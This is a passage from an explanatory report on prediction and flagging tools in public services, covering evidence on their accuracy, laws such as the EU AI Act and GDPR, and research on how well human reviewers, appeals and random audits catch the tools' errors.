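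The objection that social outcomes are hard to predict comes largely from the Fragile Families Challenge, which published its results in 2020. 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families, such as school grades and eviction, from data that social scientists had collected over 15 years. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in two of the outcomes and about a twentieth in the other four. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. Machine learning has improved greatly since then, so current models may do better, but the small difference between simple and complex methods suggests that the data were a large part of the problem.

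In Wisconsin's schools, by contrast, predictions were fairly accurate but had little proven effect. From 2012 the state used more than 40 facts about each pupil to estimate the risk that they would not finish high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk.

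The study measured whether the warnings helped by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off for a higher risk category, who had almost the same score but were labelled differently to schools. The higher-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2% to a rise of 12%. Because that interval includes both no effect and a substantial benefit, the study does not establish whether the system helped or failed.

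Schools may not have known what to do with the scores, which could explain a weak effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what they did for the pupils. This would be an institutional failure despite an accurate tool.

Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that the state needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in Wisconsin. The researchers calculate that choosing pupils by the characteristics of their schools and districts would have raised graduation rates as much as the individual scores did. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was also "much more actionable". The approach depends on Wisconsin's unusually sharp divisions between districts, and the researchers warn against applying it to places such as New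 York City.

An agency with a limited budget may have to choose between a better model and more staff. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two. Suppose an employment office wants to find the 20% of jobseekers in greatest need, can interview 20% of all jobseekers, and has a model that explains 25% of the variation in their outcomes. Under the paper's standard assumptions, the office would find about 44% of those in greatest need. It would find about 49% with a model that explained 35% of the variation, or about 58% if it kept the old model and interviewed 30% of jobseekers.

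The researchers found a similar pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Improving prediction helps more than interviewing more people mainly when the existing model explains almost nothing or almost everything, and the choice also depends on the cost of each. Their calculation assumes that interviewing someone who does not need help does no harm. This is reasonable for job counselling, but not for a fraud investigation, where interviewing more people puts more innocent people under suspicion.

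## Legal and procedural safeguards

A public body can stop a wrong flag from hurting someone by rejecting a bad tool, checking each flag before acting on it, or correcting mistakes quickly. Laws in Europe, Canada, the United States and Britain require some of these safeguards, but several of those laws cover only software that counts as AI, which excludes some of the tools that did the most damage.

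### Which software the laws cover

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or whether to reduce, revoke or reclaim them, so it would cover a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check. The list does not mention voter-roll maintenance or the choice of which contracts to cancel, and its entry on elections is about systems meant to influence how people vote.

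A system on the list must also meet the Act's definition of AI, which depends on whether the software infers how to produce its output. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a database filter or a program that calculates an average from a survey. Crosscheck was essentially a filter for identical names and birth dates, and Robodebt's central step was calculating an average. If a European government had run either, the AI Act would probably not have applied.

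The boundary between AI and other software is not sharp. The guidelines count expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules encoded by specialists, as AI, and they list "matching" among the operations such systems may use. A program like Splink can estimate its weights from data, which looks like machine learning, but the guidelines also exclude some long-established statistical methods. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

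Other rules cover different sets of systems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers automated decisions regardless of the technique used. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making expressly includes rules-based systems. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, excludes software that only follows human-defined rules.

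| Rules | Do hand-written matching rules count? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Usually not | Covers listed uses and exempts some preparatory tasks |
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes | Covers only decisions without real human involvement, and national law can authorise exceptions |
| Canada's directive | Yes | Binds federal departments but not provinces, and exempts national security systems |
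| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | Binds federal agencies but not states, and allows waivers |
| British transparency records | Sometimes | Require disclosure, not a minimum accuracy |

An AI system on the EU's list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. A government could try to describe any screening tool this way, but the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, as Smart Check did. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines the exemption is limited and organisations are expected to document their reasons for using it.

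### Before a tool goes into use

A public body should first check that the law allows both the calculation and the use of the data. This check could have stopped Robodebt, but the proposal that reached Cabinet left out the lawyers' warning. The people who approve a scheme need to see the legal advice, which otherwise offers little protection.

In an impact assessment, a government office sets out who a system could harm, how badly, and what the office will do about it. Canada's directive requires federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire, which places a system at one of four impact levels, and to publish the result. Higher levels carry stricter duties, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the EU's AI Act, explains that public authorities in the EU will have to assess how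 a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it.

The American memorandum requires an impact assessment and testing for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the AI, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memorandum replaced one from 2024, and a later administration could replace it just as easily. It would not have bound Texas or Missouri when they acted on SAVE's flags.

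An assessment can catch planning failures, such as West Bengal's attempt to check millions of flags in a few weeks. But there is little evidence that assessments work. None of the seven cases shows a paper assessment stopping a harmful system, and the agency that wants the tool usually writes the assessment. Even Amsterdam, which tested its system extensively, never properly answered the Participation Council's objection that scoring everyone was disproportionate.

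The European Union has also delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk public services. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A welfare office that introduces a risk model in November 2027 will have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the model's design before then.

One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards that developers could use to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Developers can fairly complain about rules without standards, but people applying for benefits during the delay must rely mainly on data-protection law.

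A trial on past cases is more likely than a questionnaire to show that a tool is bad. The office runs the software on cases whose correct result it already knows and doesn't act on the output. Before Robodebt, Human Services could have averaged the incomes in a few hundred files that its officers had already reviewed by hand, and compared the resulting debts with what the officers had found.

Past cases can mislead if officials chose them because they looked suspicious. Amsterdam reduced this problem by testing the first version of its model on a full year of applications, but did not do so for the reweighted version. An office needs a new trial whenever it changes the model, the threshold or the data.

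The office should then publish its results for each group as counts, not only as percentages. Four counts are enough: people it flagged correctly, people it flagged wrongly, people it missed and people it correctly left alone. Readers can use them to calculate any of the fairness measures that Amsterdam had to choose between. Readers can also see from the counts how uncertain a rate is. If 10 of the 40 flags in a small group were wrong, the error rate in the sample is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 14% and 40%.

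To count errors by ethnicity, an office needs to know people's ethnicity, which European privacy law makes difficult. The 2026 regulation eases this by letting organisations that use AI systems, as well as those that build them, process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The regulation does not require organisations that use AI systems to run such tests.

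Britain relies more on publication. Its central government departments are supposed to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. In its record for Splink, the Ministry of Justice discloses that it has no ground truth for measuring accuracy. This is useful to a defence lawyer who suspects that a client's file contains a stranger's data. But a department can publish such an admission and keep using the tool.

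### Between the flag and the decision

If an office uses flags only to screen cases, nobody loses anything because of a flag alone. GDPR Article 22 comes close to making this a right by protecting people from decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for public services, because governments can propose such laws themselves.

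An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person approve whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

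By the same reasoning, a European welfare office could not rely on officers who sign thousands of notices a day, as officers did in West Bengal. But the ruling concerned private credit, and the court did not specify exactly how much an official may rely on a score before the score becomes the decision.

Britain has since loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general restriction on automated decisions with a general permission, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, contest the result and have a person intervene. These safeguards apply when a decision had no "meaningful human involvement", so departments still have a reason to claim that their staff were meaningfully involved.

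A second source catches errors that rechecking the same record would miss, but it has to be independent of the first. Another database that copies its citizenship codes from Social Security would repeat SAVE's mistakes, while a passport or a licensing office's copy of a naturalisation certificate could reveal them. *Modernize Voter List Maintenance, Don’t Nationalize It*, a brief from Voting Rights Lab, which campaigns for voter access, reports that in some Texas counties as many as half of the flagged voters had registered through the department that holds such documents. For Robodebt, the second source would have been the employer's pay records.

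The person should also stay on the roll or keep receiving payments until the check is complete. This does not reduce the number of wrong flags, but it keeps people from being penalized while they wait, as flagged voters in Missouri were. Wisconsin's 2018 change of procedure is the best evidence that this works. American law already lets people suspected of moving keep voting during the notice period.

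Waiting for a check can also do harm. A welfare office that keeps paying someone during a four-week check may never recover the money if the flag was right. That risk is usually small compared with the risk of cutting off an eligible family's income, and it did not arise in Robodebt, where the debts were years old. In child protection, a delay could leave a child in danger, so the agency may have to act before the check is finished, but it can choose a step that is easy to reverse, such as a visit.

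### Can human reviewers catch the errors?

All these rules depend on someone noticing when the software is wrong. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and found two flaws. First, people often cannot do what the policies expect, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Second, as a result, the promise of oversight makes a faulty tool seem acceptable, and when it fails, front-line workers can be blamed for mistakes they had little chance of preventing.

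Green therefore wants to move the scrutiny from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the tool. In Amsterdam, this would have involved the elected councillors long before the month the pilot was due to start.

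Newer experiments support part of his argument. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles on 45 difficult questions about eligibility for food benefits. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question, presented as a chatbot's, and the researchers set how many were correct.

| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
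|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 76% |

Suggestions helped on average, even when many were wrong. But on the questions that caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. If 75 of 100 caseworkers would have answered such a question correctly alone, only about 25 would do so after seeing a wrong suggestion.

Caseworkers also ignored good advice. On the hardest questions, those who saw only correct suggestions were right 65% of the time, compared with 22% in the control group, but they would have scored 100% by copying every suggestion. Human reviewers can therefore introduce errors when a tool is very accurate, so adding a human check does not necessarily make decisions safer.

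The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other outside tools, so the experiment measured only their unaided judgement. An official who can open a file or call an employer has a better chance of finding an error.

A larger experiment tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The European Commission's research service recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. In a paper on the experiment, Gaudeul and her colleagues found that the professionals also rejected fair recommendations in some cases. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, and concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

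The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when they viewed AI more favourably, and when a correction took extra work. In many government systems, accepting a flag takes one click, while rejecting it means filling in a reason or asking a supervisor.

Other evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker among professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found the bias with studies that did not. Much of the evidence for the bias came from online workers who knew little about the task and were trying to finish quickly. Studies of experts doing a familiar task found much weaker evidence or none.

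Field studies have found similar results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, reports that the first randomised field trial of a court risk score, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect on the main outcomes. Eiermann and colleagues found that child-welfare workers in Douglas County usually explained away scores they disagreed with. These findings should ease fears that officials will obey a machine blindly, but they are less reassuring about whether officials can tell a good score from a bad one.

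Corrêa and colleagues (2025), legal scholars who study the AI Act, point out that oversight can also make a named person accountable for a decision. A citizen can ask an official to explain a removal, and a court can examine what the official did. However, this accountability is fair only if the official had the power to decide otherwise.

This condition is often not met. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, lists several mistaken beliefs, including that a decision is not automated if a person supervises the system and that human supervisors have the authority to decide. Booth officers in West Bengal knew that many spelling mismatches were trivial, but they had no written instructions allowing them to clear the voter.

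Rule-based systems can be especially hard to challenge. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide whether people qualify for benefits. A public algorithm register states that the caseworker has the final say. The paper calls this "a comforting but shaky reassurance". Staff may trust Avola more than a statistical model because it appears to simply apply the law. The paper describes ways the system could fail but does not measure how often caseworkers overrule it.

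Review works better when reviewers have to look for evidence before accepting a system's output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, cites research that found independent checking to be among the most effective remedies for automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says reviewers should know they may override the system, practise on cases where it is known to be wrong, and not suffer in their careers for working more slowly.

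A reviewer who sees only the flag and the data behind it can at best repeat the calculation. The successful reviews in these cases used information that the system did not. Brianna Lennon cleared a Boone County voter with a form that SAVE did not have. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, social workers heard the new allegation, which the risk score did not take into account.

An office can also test its reviewers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. They told some experts that the score came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. One of the researchers said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

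A benefits office could use the same method by slipping 50 invented files with known errors into its officers' normal work. If the officers caught 30, the office could estimate that they catch 60% of such errors, give or take about 14 percentage points. The test would put no real applicant at risk, and it would provide the kind of evidence that Green wants to see before an office relies on human review.

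### One officer and 2,000 flags

The time available sets a limit on any review. Suppose an election office receives 2,000 flags and gives one officer ten working days of eight hours to deal with them. That is 80 hours, or 4,800 minutes, so the officer has:

$$\frac{10 \times 8 \times 60}{2{,}000} = 2.4 \text{ minutes per flag}$$

This is enough time to open a record, compare two names and click a button, but not to retrieve an old registration form, telephone the voter or wait for a reply. The process still formally counts as human review of every case.

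If each flag takes fifteen minutes to check, the officer could properly check 320 people in the ten days. Checking all 2,000 would take 500 hours, or about twelve and a half weeks for one officer. Seven officers could finish within the ten days.

The office's default determines what happens to the other 1,680 people. Suppose 22% of the flags are wrong, the share that the Bipartisan Policy Center found for SAVE in four jurisdictions. If the office removes everyone it has not had time to check, it will remove about 370 eligible voters. If it keeps everyone on the roll until they are checked, those voters will stay registered, but so will about 1,310 ineligible people.

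A second database would help mainly by protecting eligible people. Of the 2,000 flags, 440 would be wrong. If licence records held proof of eligibility for half of those people, an automatic comparison would clear 220 of them before the officer started, halving the number of eligible people at risk. The officer would still need 445 hours to check the remaining 1,780 flags properly, a reduction of only 11%.

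The office should therefore do this calculation before it asks for the flags. Training can't make up for giving the officer 2.4 minutes to do fifteen minutes' work. If the office can't add staff or extend the deadline, it can request a smaller batch and start with the flags most likely to be right.

### Reasons, notice and appeal

A person affected by a decision needs to know what the office relied on, preferably before the decision takes effect. A useful notice to a naturalised voter would state that her Social Security record from 2008 lists her as a noncitizen, and that a naturalisation certificate would correct it. If the notice only calls her a noncitizen, she can't tell which record to correct. Clear reasons could also have exposed Robodebt's income averaging earlier.

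In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. Giving them a complicated algorithm is not enough. The right applies only to automated decisions under the GDPR, so a government that has added a nominal human reviewer may argue that its decisions are not covered.

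Notice has to arrive in time and by a route the person uses. In Wisconsin, only about a fifth of the people known to have been wrongly flagged returned the postcard. According to Voting Rights Lab, a 2025 Wyoming law requires officials to contact voters by both email and post. This should reach more people, but the group gives no figures on whether it has.

An appeal should be able to correct both the individual case and the rule behind it. Australia's tribunal corrected only individual cases under Robodebt. A better law would require an agency that loses such a case to appeal or reopen every similar decision. It would also make the agency prove that the person is ineligible, since the agency chose to act and can usually obtain records more easily than the person can.

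Speed matters as much as fairness in an appeal about voting, because a ruling after the election comes too late, as it did for many people in West Bengal. If an office cannot hear an appeal before the election, it can let the person vote and set the ballot aside until it decides. This protects the vote if someone examines the ballot before the count is final.

Local officials also need the power to fix obvious mistakes without an appeal, which the officers in Goa lacked. Officials can misuse this power, for example by reinstating friends, so the system should record who made each change and on what evidence. The central office could also use these records to see which flags local staff keep reversing.

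### Random audits

Appeals are a biased measure of a tool's errors because they come from people who received the notice, understood it and had documents. An audit of a random sample avoids this bias. If auditors check 400 randomly chosen flags and find 88 wrong, the office can estimate that 22% of all its flags are wrong, give or take about 4 percentage points. West Bengal could have checked 400 of its millions of flags in 100 hours, at fifteen minutes each, if its files were good enough to settle the cases.

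Auditors should also check people the tool did not flag, since nobody in that group has a reason to complain. How much they learn depends on how common the problem is. If 3% of welfare files contain a serious error, a random sample of 1,000 would turn up about 30. But if an election office checks 3,000 unflagged voters and finds no ineligible ones, the true share could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or 1,000 ineligible voters on a roll of a million.

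Random checks put some burden on people who have given no cause for suspicion. An office can reduce this burden by searching its own files first and contacting people only if the files leave doubt. Amsterdam's proposed investigations of randomly chosen welfare recipients would be more intrusive than this approach. They would also allow a fair comparison between randomly chosen and suspected cases only if the investigators did not know which were which. Otherwise, they might look harder at people their colleagues already suspected.
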